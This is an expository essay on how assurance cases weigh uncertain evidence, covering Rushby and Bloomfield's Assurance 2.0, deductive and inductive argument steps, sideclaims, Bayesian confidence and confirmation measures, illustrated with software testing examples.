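# Weighing evidence in assurance cases: when uncertain evidence is treated as true

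## Assurance cases and the evidence they rest on

An assurance case is a structured argument, together with its evidence, that a system has some critical property, usually safety or security. The system might be the flight-control software of an airliner or the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a common definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. A pump that is safe on a hospital ward may be unsafe in a moving ambulance, so its makers would need a separate argument for the ambulance.

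Older methods of assurance leave the argument out. Under DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, developers of the most critical software must meet 71 "objectives", which include reviews, analyses and tests. The guidelines specify what evidence to produce, but a reader has to guess why that evidence is enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, considers the explicit argument the main novelty of assurance cases.

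### Who writes a case, and for what decision

A system's developers normally write its assurance case, and regulators, certifiers or independent evaluators judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe these as quite different jobs in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, one of several works in which they set out Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building and judging such cases. Developers have to explore every aspect of the system and satisfy themselves that it is safe. Evaluators need to understand why the system has the claimed property, follow the overall argument and examine a few areas of particular interest closely, but they do not rebuild the case or check every detail. They then decide, or recommend, whether to deploy the system in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to write a "sentencing statement" that records their understanding of the system, their assessment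 of the case and their decision.

Deciding whether to deploy a system is the clearest use of a safety case, but not the only one. Feakins and colleagues stress that a case should accompany a system from the start of development until decommissioning, and they criticize much recent work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for arguing for safety only at release. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that the decision-makers in this field may be executives with little technical background. Outside reviewers have also started to take part, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses one such review, of a case from Google DeepMind.

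Testing alone cannot establish that the most critical systems are safe enough, because it would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, work this out for airliners. Regulations require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type. That life is between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no worse than about one in a billion per hour. If testers run a system for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the best prediction they can make is a roughly 50% chance of getting through another *n* hours without one. To support a rate of one in a billion per hour, they would need about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

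Authorities certify airliners anyway because the design and the checks made during development give them reason to think that the software contains few critical faults or none. If they are 95% confident of this beforehand, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* hours without failure likely. Developers use the assurance case to set out the reasons for this confidence.

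### Origins

The practice began in the British nuclear industry. Rushby dates the first safety cases for reactor designs to the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and the legal requirement for them to 1965. Offshore oil followed after 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the industry. Rushby reports that reportable accidents offshore in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but much else may have changed after the disaster, so the figure is only weak evidence for safety cases. These early cases were largely narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for its shutdown system. The engineers on the safety case found no good way to fit computers into it, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to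 the safety goals. During the 1990s practitioners began to lay out the argument as a structure of linked claims. They later extended the method from safety to security and other properties, and adopted the broader name "assurance case".

### Claims, argument and evidence

Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), two notations from the 1990s, are still widely used. They differ mostly in the shapes used in their diagrams. In both, an assurance case has three parts.

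A claim is a statement about the system or its environment that is either true or false, such as "there is no unreachable code". Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment, such as the results of a test campaign, the minutes of a design review, or the output of a tool that analyzes code without running it. The argument connects evidence to claims through two kinds of step. An evidential step supports a claim directly with evidence, and a reasoning step derives a claim from other claims. The case can be drawn as a tree, with the top claim ("the system is safe to deploy") at the root and the evidence at the leaves. Each step needs a written justification. It may also need a sideclaim, a stated condition that must hold for the step to be sound.

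An assurance argument usually gets from evidence to a useful claim in two steps. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, engineers test some software and record how much of its code the tests exercised. The first step is to a measured claim, which describes the evidence itself, here that the tests reached the specified coverage. The second is to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system, here that the software contains no unreachable code. (Leftover debugging code is a typical example. It should never run, but a fault might cause it to.) The measured claim is close to a matter of record, and Bloomfield and Rushby are willing to give it a probability of 1. An assessor can more easily go wrong in the second step, which depends on a sideclaim. Here the sideclaim might be that the engineers measured coverage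 on the code the machine executes, not on the source code from which a compiler produced it.

The same report contains a small argument about testing. Its top claim is that a piece of software is correct, and three other claims support it:

- The software passed its tests.
- The specification is right, meaning that it captures what people actually need the software to do.
- The test oracle is right. The oracle is the means of judging each test result, and it could be a second program, a table of expected outputs or an engineer reading a log.

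It is easy to see why the argument needs all three. If the specification is wrong, the software may match it perfectly and still do harm. If the oracle is wrong, a long list of passes may mean very little. Yet the three claims do not have equal backing. Test data stand behind the first claim and a separate supporting argument behind the second, while the third has nothing behind it at all: Bloomfield and Rushby mark it as an assumption. (Their diagram also includes a claim about how engineers generate the tests, which they set aside to keep the example short.)

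### Deductive and inductive steps

A reasoning step is deductive when the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion. If every valve on the platform passed inspection, and this is a valve on the platform, then it passed inspection. A step is inductive when its premises strongly suggest the conclusion without guaranteeing it: this valve has opened every day for ten years, so it will open tomorrow. (Mathematical induction is a different thing, and an unlucky clash of names.)

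An argument is valid when its premises, if true, guarantee its conclusion. The premises themselves may be false. For example, "All software that compiles is correct; this software compiles; therefore it is correct" is valid, but its first premise is false. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, uses the example of a formally verified version of the ontological argument for the existence of God. The proof is correct, and he expects most readers to respond by examining the premises closely.

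The testing argument is not valid as it stands. Tests only sample what a program can do, so the software could pass every test, under a good specification and a faultless oracle, and still fail on an untried input. The step from the three claims to "the software is correct" is therefore inductive. Making it deductive requires another premise, roughly that any software that passes tests this thorough, under a correct oracle, meets its specification. The "theory of testing" in the diagram serves as this premise. Adding it makes the step valid, but the doubt about untried inputs remains. That doubt now applies to a specific premise instead of the whole step, so a reviewer can identify it and ask for reasons.

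Practitioners disagree about whether the inductive steps common in current assurance cases should be made deductive. The engineers who developed the first structured cases thought inductive steps were unavoidable, since no one can collect complete evidence about a real system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every reasoning step to become deductive eventually, because doubts then "have nowhere to hide".

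### Confidence before and after the evidence

Premises about real systems are rarely certain, so assessors need to express how strongly they believe them. They usually use subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that represents a person's degree of belief in a claim. An engineer who thinks nine to one are fair odds that the oracle is right has a confidence of 0.9 in that claim and a doubt of 0.1. In the testing example, Bloomfield and Rushby assign confidences of 97% to the passed tests, 99% to the specification and 92% to the oracle, figures they say they "plucked from the air".

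Confidence in a claim is distinct from the claim itself, though the distinction is easy to forget when the claim also concerns something uncertain. Barrett and colleagues illustrate it with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% describes the forecasting record and is not part of the prediction.

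Evidence changes confidence. An assessor's probability for a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability after seeing it is the posterior. Someone who is neutral about a claim (0.5) and then reads a convincing analysis may end up at 0.9. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. For a claim C and evidence E,

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [ P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C) ]

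where P(C) is the prior, P(C | E) is the posterior, and P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true.

For example, with invented numbers, an assessor starts with a prior of 0.9 that the oracle is right. The developers then run a trial in which the oracle and a panel of experienced engineers judge the same few hundred test results, and the two agree on every one. If the oracle is right, the probability of such agreement is perhaps 0.98, since the engineers might make mistakes. If the oracle is wrong, the probability is perhaps 0.3, since its fault may affect only rare cases that the trial missed. The posterior is 0.882 / (0.882 + 0.03), or about 0.967, so the assessor's doubt has dropped from 10% to a little over 3%.

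More trials would shrink it further, but for anyone who began with some doubt, the posterior reaches 1 only if P(E | not C), the last term in the formula, is zero. This would mean that a faulty oracle had no chance of passing the trial, which real tests and reviews can rarely guarantee.

### Reasoning from premises that are only probable

The two halves of an assurance case, its reasoning and its evidence, do not fit together very well. Rushby distinguishes doubt about our reasoning from doubt about our knowledge. He thinks automated proof tools could largely eliminate the first. The second is harder to eliminate, and it separates a safety case from an ordinary formal proof, because whoever writes a safety case must justify that the premises are true of the actual system rather than take them as given. In another paper of the same year, *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*,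 Rushby (2013) asks for an argument that approaches the standards of mathematical proof even though its premises, the evidence, may be equivocal.

In the testing example, an assessor can establish by logic that the software is correct *if* the tests passed, the specification is right, the oracle is right and the testing was thorough enough. The report on the oracle trial raises the assessor's confidence that the oracle is right from 90% to about 97%, but does not establish it. Ordinary deduction has no way to represent that partial confidence.

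Evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2020 paper, imagine that developers support an oracle by extensive validation against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have changed "a little" since then. Without more detail, the old validation doesn't show how the oracle handles what changed.

One response to uncertain evidence is to calculate with probabilities all the way up to the top claim. Assurance 2.0 instead has assessors settle the uncertainty at the bottom of the tree, before the logic begins, by weighing the evidence for each claim that rests directly on it. In the simplest version, they ask whether the claim's posterior probability exceeds some threshold *t*, though Bloomfield and Rushby also want them to use confirmation measures to check that the evidence itself favors the claim over its denial. If the evidence is weighty enough,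 the assessors accept the claim, using it as a premise without being certain of it. In his 2015 report, Rushby writes that they may treat it as a "settled fact".

Once the evidence for a claim meets the threshold, assessors reason as if the claim were true. Suppose the threshold for the oracle is 95%. An assessor who is 96.7% confident that the oracle is right accepts that premise. If the evidence for the other premises also suffices, the assessor accepts them too and deduces that the software is correct. The remaining 3.3% does not enter into the deduction, which would be the same at 99.99% confidence. At 94%, the premise could not be used, and the developers would have to find better evidence or a different argument. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a numerical estimate of confidence in the whole case, but separately, once the logic is in order.

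In 2015 Rushby described "a radical proposal" to confine uncertainty to the evidential steps and make all the reasoning above them deductive. He left open whether it could work in practice.

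## Separating the logic of an argument from the strength of its evidence

Rushby came to this proposal in stages, starting from a worry about how reliably people review safety cases. A case for a real system typically runs to thousands of pages. Rushby reports that Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, and that the two reviewers of each case found considerably different flaws. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) suggests imagining a good case changed slightly so that its argument no longer works, and asks how confident anyone can be that a human reviewer would notice.

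Rushby proposed giving part of the job to a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The arguments in safety cases are large but simple, so he expected theorem provers to check them easily. Experts would then have more time for the questions that need their judgment.

### What a theorem prover can check

Rushby tried the idea on a small example by Michael Holloway of NASA. A control system has three known hazards. Its developers have eliminated one and made the other two sufficiently unlikely, so they argue that the system is acceptably safe. In logic, the core of this argument is the rule that the system is safe if it handles every hazard.

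To apply the rule, someone has to establish that the three known hazards are the only ones, which a theorem prover cannot do. Rushby therefore attached the hazard analysis to the argument as a document, along with a premise that the document is good enough. Reviewers who are satisfied with the document assert the premise, and the theorem prover treats it as true. Rushby admits that the deduction is trivial, but it is useful because the theorem prover can list every human judgment the conclusion depends on.

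When Rushby returned to the example in 2013, he found that nothing connected one claim in Holloway's text to the hazards. The claim is that the developers built the software to suitable "integrity levels", which are grades of rigor in development. Presumably the calculations for two of the hazards assumed reliable software, and the claim was there to support that assumption. A human reader can fill in such a link without noticing that it is missing, but a theorem prover cannot. This is one toy example, and in 2010 Rushby said he did not know whether flawed reasoning was much of a threat in real cases.

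By 2013 he distinguished "logic doubt", which concerns the reasoning, from "epistemic doubt", which concerns our knowledge of the system and its surroundings. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 contains a similar distinction. As *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) summarizes it, confidence in a conclusion depends on the validity of the inference and on confidence in the premises.

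Theorem provers deal with doubts about an argument's logic. For other doubts, Rushby proposes a proof rule that he describes as "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. A whole safety case could then consist of a single appeal to an expert, so he wants developers to break large informal justifications into smaller ones and connect them by explicit reasoning. It also helps to ask experts for no more than the argument requires. For example, a simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in any circumstances, but the safety case may only need the maximum stopping distance. Doubts about that limit should be easier to settle than doubts about all the equations in the simulation.

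### Evidential steps and reasoning steps

Rushby (2015) gives the full proposal in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*. He wants to treat evidence and reasoning differently, but many existing arguments contain steps that cite both evidence and other claims, and these steps need rewriting first.

Suppose, to invent an example, that the makers of a hospital pump claim that its alarm will sound whenever the tube is blocked. They give two reasons. One is a claim, that the pressure sensor detects every blockage, which they support with bench measurements. The other is a piece of evidence, the log of several hundred alarm trials. To separate the two, Rushby would insert a new claim between the log and the conclusion. Here it could be that the alarm sounds whenever the sensor detects a blockage. The log supports the new claim in an evidential step, and the conclusion then follows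 from two claims in a reasoning step:

- The sensor detects every blockage.
- The alarm sounds whenever the sensor detects a blockage.
- Therefore, the alarm sounds whenever the tube is blocked.

The reasoning step is now deductive. The log still does not prove that the alarm will sound *every* time, but that doubt is confined to one evidential step. Rewriting the argument also made the developers state what the log was supposed to show, which the original left unclear.

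In Rushby's method, assessors weigh all the evidence in an evidential step together, because one item can change the value of another. He illustrates this with a Bayesian belief network, a model of several uncertain quantities whose probabilities depend on each other. In his model, engineers derive the test oracle from the specification, so a bad specification usually leads to a bad oracle, and a bad oracle makes the test results less informative. Rushby reports that a faulty system has a 33% chance of passing its tests, and that this falls to 13% if the engineers start testing only after a separate assessment has given them high confidence that the specification is testable. (He made up the inputs, and the ones he prints give about 14% and 8% instead, but the chance still falls.) The specification assessment is valuable mainly because it makes the test results more trustworthy, so an assessor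 who scored the two separately would miss most of its value.

In a reasoning step, by contrast, the conclusion counts as true only if every supporting claim is true. Excellent evidence about the pump's sensor cannot compensate for an alarm that fails to sound. Rushby takes it as a sign that developers are weighing evidence, and should do so in an evidential step, if they want to argue that one of several supporting claims would be enough.

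The argument as a whole remains inductive, since its premises could be false, but the reasoning above the evidential steps works like a proof.

### Natural Language Deductivism and soundness

Assurance 2.0 adopts this scheme and calls it Natural Language Deductivism. Barrett and colleagues, who apply it to frontier AI, place it midway between everyday argument and formal proof. Developers write claims in ordinary language and connect them deductively. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the premises, unlike the axioms of a mathematical proof, only have to be "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is only reasonable or plausible too. However, they set a high bar for what counts as reasonable.

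Assessors then check whether the argument is valid and whether it is sound. Validity mostly depends on whether the steps fit together. If the pump's developers rely on the claim that the sensor detects every blockage, the argument below must establish exactly that claim. The logic would be faulty if one step established that the sensor detects every *complete* blockage and the next relied on it detecting every blockage. Software for drawing assurance cases largely prevents this fault, because both steps share a single box containing the claim. But the claim in the box may refer to every blockage even though the measurements beneath it cover only complete ones. Bloomfield and Rushby classify this as unsoundness, and finding it requires someone who understands what the words mean.

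In Assurance 2.0, a valid argument is sound if the evidence in every evidential step is weighty enough to pass its threshold and every reasoning step has an indefeasible justification, one so good that no credible new information would overturn it. People had good reason to accept the premises of such an argument, but its conclusion may still be false, whereas a sound argument in a logic textbook has true premises and therefore a true conclusion. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) gives "true" a similarly practical meaning, treating a guarantee as true or accepted when the case behind it is grounded well enough in reality to justify decisions that depend on it.

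Soundness is also all or nothing. If assessors lower their thresholds and developers supply weaker evidence that still meets them, the case remains sound, although it surely deserves less confidence. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby treat soundness as only one of four perspectives on a case, along with probabilistic assessment, a search for objections and a review of the remaining risks.

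### From a measured claim to a useful claim

The earlier example of unreachable code shows how evidence enters such an argument. For critical aircraft software, engineers measure test coverage by a strict criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. The measured claim is that the tests reached this coverage. It needs a sideclaim about where the record came from, for instance that the engineers tested the real software and that the coverage tool works properly.

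A theory of testing justifies the next step, to the useful claim that the software contains no unreachable code: if the tests between them exercised all of the code, then all of it is reachable. Adding the sideclaim that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code makes the step deductive. In symbols, with W for the sideclaim, M for the measured claim and U for the useful claim, the step has the form

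W → (M → U)

which is logically equivalent to

(W and M) → U

A sideclaim is logically another premise, and developers have to support it like any other. They write it separately because the measured claim describes the test results, while the sideclaim states when one may draw the conclusion from them.

Assessors judge how well the evidence supports the useful claim, since the measured claim is rarely in much doubt. This makes the division between reasoning steps and evidential steps less clear than in Rushby's 2015 paper. The step from the claim about coverage to the claim about unreachable code looks like a reasoning step because it derives one claim from another, but Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to judge at this step whether the evidence is weighty enough.

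Writing out the measured claim can expose a mistake. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seems to be a reason to armor the fuselage. Bloomfield and Rushby first try the measured claim that the fuselage suffers the heaviest damage. But the useful claim concerns survival, and all the data came from planes that had survived, so the measured claim should be that the fuselage can take the heaviest damage without bringing down the plane. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, recommended putting the armor where there were no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. His reasoning also has a sideclaim, which Bloomfield and Rushby do not spell out, that enemy fire hit the different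 parts of the planes roughly in proportion to their size.

### The case for deductive steps

Another of Holloway's examples concerns a teenager, Jon, who wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game. Jon's father asks for an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. Tim has met all the legal requirements, has never had an accident and has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. These points all seem relevant, but Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether they are the most important ones and whether they are enough. The father might well hesitate without being able to say what is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby object to inductive steps because each contains an "anonymous doubt" of this kind.

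Rushby develops the objection into an argument. An inductive step has the form

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *suggest* c

and some missing premise *a* would make it deductive:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *imply* c

If nobody can imagine a premise *a* that would close the gap in an inductive step, the step is a fallacy. If the developers know something about *a*, it would be irresponsible to leave it out. If they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how much doubt it represents. Rushby concludes that no one can tell how large the gap in an inductive step is.

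The last part of this argument is weak because people can often estimate how frequently an inference fails without knowing why. An insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers to estimate Tim's chance of a crash this year without knowing what might cause it. Assurance 2.0 can accommodate such estimates, since *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows claims to state probabilities. The developers could claim that drivers like Tim have an accident rate below some figure and support the claim with the records and a statistical theory. The father would then have to decide whether that rate is low enough.

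Rushby's other reason for preferring deductive steps is more practical, and stronger. Nobody can take in a large assurance case all at once, so reviewers have to check it one step at a time. For a deductive step, they can ask whether the premises, if true, guarantee the conclusion. An inductive step leaves a gap between the two, so reviewers also have to ask whether the gap matters. If it does not, the developers could have called the step deductive. If something elsewhere in the case makes up for the gap, reviewers have to find it, and they are no longer checking one step at a time.

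Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists develop a separate theory of safe driving by young men. The theory would state which observable facts about a driver are enough to conclude that he is safe, perhaps the same four that Holloway chose. Jon's father would not have to work this out himself, but he would need reasons to think that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim. These reasons would appear in the case as sideclaims.

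Rushby acknowledges that it may be very difficult to build a whole argument out of deductive steps. He responds that assurance really is difficult, and that inductive steps make an argument look easier only by hiding the difficulty. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby allow exceptions and aim for a case that is "as deductive as possible". *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies an automated reasoning engine to these cases and also describes them as predominantly deductive.

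### Rival accounts of argument

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term "Natural Language Deductivism" as a pejorative to stress that this style does not adequately represent informal argument. Her point is understandable, because people in a debate seldom offer premises that would guarantee their conclusions, and a reader who supplies the missing premises may end up with an argument the speaker never made.

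Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are setting a standard for assurance cases, not describing how people debate. Engineers construct these cases deliberately, so they can be asked to make them deductive even if nobody argues that way in everyday conversation. This is a good answer for new cases, but it helps less with an old, informal one, where an evaluator has to guess which extra premises the developers would have accepted.

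Stephen Toulmin argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that deductive logic privileged one kind of reasoning and neglected others that matter more in practice. Rushby repeats one of his examples: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. In Toulmin's model, the *claim* is that Peterson is not a Catholic, and the *grounds* are that he is a Swede. The *warrant*, which connects the two, is that scarcely any Swedes are Catholics. "Almost certainly" is the *qualifier*. The model also allows for *backing*, such as church membership figures that support the warrant, and a *rebuttal*, a circumstance in which the inference would fail, such as Peterson having Catholic parents.

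Toulmin influenced the engineers who developed structured safety cases. His claims, grounds and warrants have close counterparts in their notations, but his qualifier mostly disappeared. Rushby thinks developers who use inductive steps should bring it back, so that readers can see which steps are meant to guarantee their conclusions.

He rejects the rest of Toulmin's approach because it gives up the separation between reasoning and subject matter. He sees some appeal in this for ethics or aesthetics, where people may not share any premises, but he thinks doubts about an engineered system are doubts about facts and give no reason to change the logic. He also suspects that Toulmin's model reflects the limits of print, where authors have to anticipate every objection. With a theorem prover, a reviewer can change a premise and immediately see the effect on the conclusion. There is little experimental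 evidence either way. Adelman and colleagues had people use Toulmin's approach to evaluate arguments in two invented magazine articles, and the results were inconclusive.

One advantage of Toulmin's qualifier is that "almost certainly" stays attached to the conclusion. In Assurance 2.0, it drops out once an assessor accepts the premise. But Toulmin did not originally have long chains of steps in mind, and it is unclear what "almost certainly" should become after ten steps.

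Defeasible logics are designed for reasoning that new information can overturn. From "Tweety is a bird" and "birds can fly", we conclude that Tweety can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In ordinary logic, adding the premises "Tweety is a penguin" and "penguins can't fly" would create a contradiction, from which anything follows. A defeasible logic has rules for resolving such conflicts, for example by preferring the more specific premise.

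Rushby considers this useful for a robot whose sensors disagree or a doctor in an emergency room, who must act on whatever information is available. But when the premises of an assurance case conflict, he wants its developers to find and correct the wrong one, then reason in the ordinary way. That is reasonable before deployment, when they usually have time, but harder when new information arrives after people have started relying on the system. Rushby does borrow one idea from these logics for exploring a case. He attaches a switch to each premise, so that "birds can fly" becomes "unless there is an objection about flying, birds can fly", and a reviewer can turn on the objection to see which conclusions fail.

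### Does a sideclaim only move the doubt?

Adding the premise that Peterson is not one of the few Catholic Swedes would make the argument about him deductively valid. But the new premise is exactly as doubtful as the original conclusion and means almost the same thing.

Sideclaims in assurance cases can have the same problem. Suppose engineers have dealt with every hazard on their list but are unsure whether the list is complete. If they add the sideclaim "all hazards were identified", they can validly conclude that the system is safe, even though they know no more about it than they did before.

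Rushby does not deny this. In one of his 2013 papers, he says that justifying the premise "these are all the hazards" would be a major part of the safety case, but that formal verification does not cover it. In the other, he suspects that showing our knowledge of a system to be complete will be much harder than showing it to be correct. By 2015 he was considering a similar objection. Assessors can accept a claim on fairly weak evidence and deduce the conclusion from it, or they can use the same evidence as strong support for a weaker claim that only suggests the conclusion, and arguably there is no difference. Rushby still prefers the deductive version for what he calls a pragmatic reason, that there is a rigorous procedure for evaluating deductive steps but not inductive ones.

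The best defense of sideclaims is that people can examine a doubt once it is stated. Reviewers who read "all hazards were identified" can ask who looked for the hazards, what method they used, how well it has worked on similar systems, and whether anyone considered hazards in combination. They can refute the sideclaim by pointing to a single hazard that the engineers missed. Bloomfield and Rushby expect developers to support such statements with evidence. In their 2020 example about testing, the argument lists three threats to the soundness of the tests and includes a sideclaim that there are no others, for which they want support comparable to a hazard analysis. If the developers had just marked the step "inductive", reviewers would have known that something might be missing but not where to look.

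How much this helps depends on the sideclaim. A reviewer can look up whether engineers measured coverage on the executable code. Even the premise about Peterson becomes useful if somebody can ask Peterson. It is much harder to establish that a list of hazards is complete, because the evidence is mostly that competent people followed a good method, and they can still miss hazards. Once assessors accept that the list is complete, they reason as if no other hazards existed, so they need to weigh the evidence for its completeness especially carefully.

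## Measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim

Before accepting a claim, assessors need to judge how good the evidence for it is. One measure is the posterior, the probability of the claim given the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a natural measure of confidence in the claim, but point out that it is not the same as confidence that the evidence justifies the claim. An assessor who was almost sure of the claim beforehand will have a high posterior even if the evidence added nothing.

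### Why a high posterior is not enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people have a disease and that a test always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the 10 with the disease and 99 healthy people test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 9% chance of having the disease, and the claim that she is healthy has a posterior probability of 91%. An assessor who accepted every claim with a posterior probability above 90% would accept that she is healthy and could cite the positive test as evidence.

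The positive test lowered the probability that she is healthy from 99% to 91%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses a rare disease to separate two meanings of "confirm". Evidence can confirm a claim by leaving it highly probable, or by making it more probable than it was. The statistician I. J. Good insisted on the second meaning in 1968. He wrote that if a hypothesis is almost certain given the evidence but was even more certain without it, nobody should say that the evidence confirmed it.

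A confirmation measure is a formula that puts a number on confirmation in Good's sense. It is positive if the evidence raises the probability of the claim, negative if the evidence lowers it, and zero if the evidence makes no difference. A result can therefore support a claim only if the opposite result would have counted against it. This is a useful check on developers, who might present a code review as a sign of good software whether it found no faults or forty, arguing in the second case that the reviewers were thorough. At most one of those results can support the claim.

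Assessors also need the posterior. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a card is drawn from a deck and the evidence is that it is an ace. This raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, a thirteenfold increase. The ace of hearts is red, yet learning that the card is an ace gives no reason to think it is red. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that when a claim has several parts, such as "ace" and "hearts", every part needs its own support. Checking the posterior would also stop an assessor from accepting that the card is the ace of hearts, since a claim with a 75% chance of being false should not pass any sensible threshold.

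In Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, assessors first use confirmation measures to decide whether the evidence discriminates well enough between the claim and its denial, then take the posterior probability as their confidence in the claim.

### Four confirmation measures

In the formulas below, C is the useful claim and E is the measured claim. The logarithms are to base 10.

Alan Turing and Good developed the following measure while breaking codes during the Second World War:

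Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the evidence does not help decide whether the claim is true. Multiplying the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, so evidence with a ratio of 3 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 27 to 1. A score of 1 on Good's measure means the odds have grown tenfold, and a score of 2 means a hundredfold. The logarithm is convenient because the scores of independent pieces of evidence can be added.

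John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure in 1952 that uses the same two probabilities:

KO(C, E) = [ P(E | C) − P(E | not C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | not C) ]

The measure runs from −1, when the evidence refutes the claim, to 1, when the evidence proves it. If the likelihood ratio is *r*, the measure equals (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), so it always ranks evidence in the same order as Good's. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, call measures that always agree on ranking "ordinally equivalent". However, large likelihood ratios get nearly identical scores. A ratio of 100 scores 0.980 and a ratio of 1,000 scores 0.998, although the second multiplies the odds by ten times as much. Anyone who sets a threshold needs to know whether evidence *substantially* favors one hypothesis over another. Vassend (2017), in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence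 thesis*, argues that a ranking cannot establish this, so ordinally equivalent measures should not automatically count as equivalent.

The measure named after the economist John Maynard Keynes depends on how many times more probable the claim has become:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

By Bayes' theorem, this equals log [ P(E | C) / P(E) ]. Evidence therefore scores well if it is likely given the claim but would otherwise be surprising. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that developers should look for surprising evidence. For instance, once some tests have passed, more passes of the same kind will not be surprising, so a different method such as static analysis may provide stronger support.

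The last of the four is just the number of percentage points by which the claim's probability has risen:

Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

It carries the name of the philosopher Ellery Eells, although Crupi and colleagues credit it to Rudolf Carnap.

Keynes's and Eells's measures have a ceiling that depends on the prior, because no posterior can exceed 1. A claim that starts at 50% can score at most 0.30 on Keynes's measure and 0.50 on Eells's. For a claim that starts at 99%, the maximum scores are 0.0044 and 0.01. Both measures can therefore give high scores only when the claim started well short of certainty, whereas Good's measure has no such ceiling.

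Keynes also wrote about the "weight" of an argument, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), but he meant the amount of relevant evidence, whichever side it favors. Someone who has never tossed a particular coin may give it a 50% chance of landing heads. If it then lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, their estimate for the next toss is still 50%, so the tosses score zero on all four measures as evidence for the claim that the next toss will be heads. But the weight in Keynes's sense has grown, because the estimate now rests on far more evidence.

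Assurance 2.0 uses "weight" in Good's sense, in which weighty evidence strongly favors the claim over its denial. Weight in this sense does not measure how much evidence there is. For example, two assessors might both move from 90% to 95% confidence in a test oracle, one after reading a short summary and the other after a year of trials with mixed results. All four measures give them the same score, even though the assessor who read the summary has much more reason to expect to change their mind.

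### The testing example in numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby's network model of software testing has enough numbers to try out all four measures. The previous section described an earlier version of this model. The claim is that the software is correct, and the evidence is that it passed its tests.

The assessors start out 99% confident that the specification is right. Software built from a right specification has a 99% chance of being correct, and software built from a wrong one has a 50% chance. The prior probability that the software is correct is therefore

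0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.9851

Bloomfield and Rushby report that correct software has a 98.53% probability of passing its tests, compared with 33.07% for incorrect software. If the tests succeed, the posterior probability that the software is correct is 99.49%.

The tests added little to that posterior, because the assessors were already 98.51% confident that the software was correct before anyone ran them. The likelihood ratio is only about 3 (98.53/33.07). Failed tests would not have been decisive either, since they would have left a 59.21% chance that the software is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that testing has "rather poor evidential weight" in this model, and they attribute this partly to the test oracle, whose quality nobody has assessed.

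If engineers first check that the specification is testable, correct software has a 99.45% chance of passing and incorrect software has a 13.33% chance, so the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5.

| | Tests alone | Tests after the testability check |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 98.51% | 98.90% |
| Posterior | 99.49% | 99.85% |
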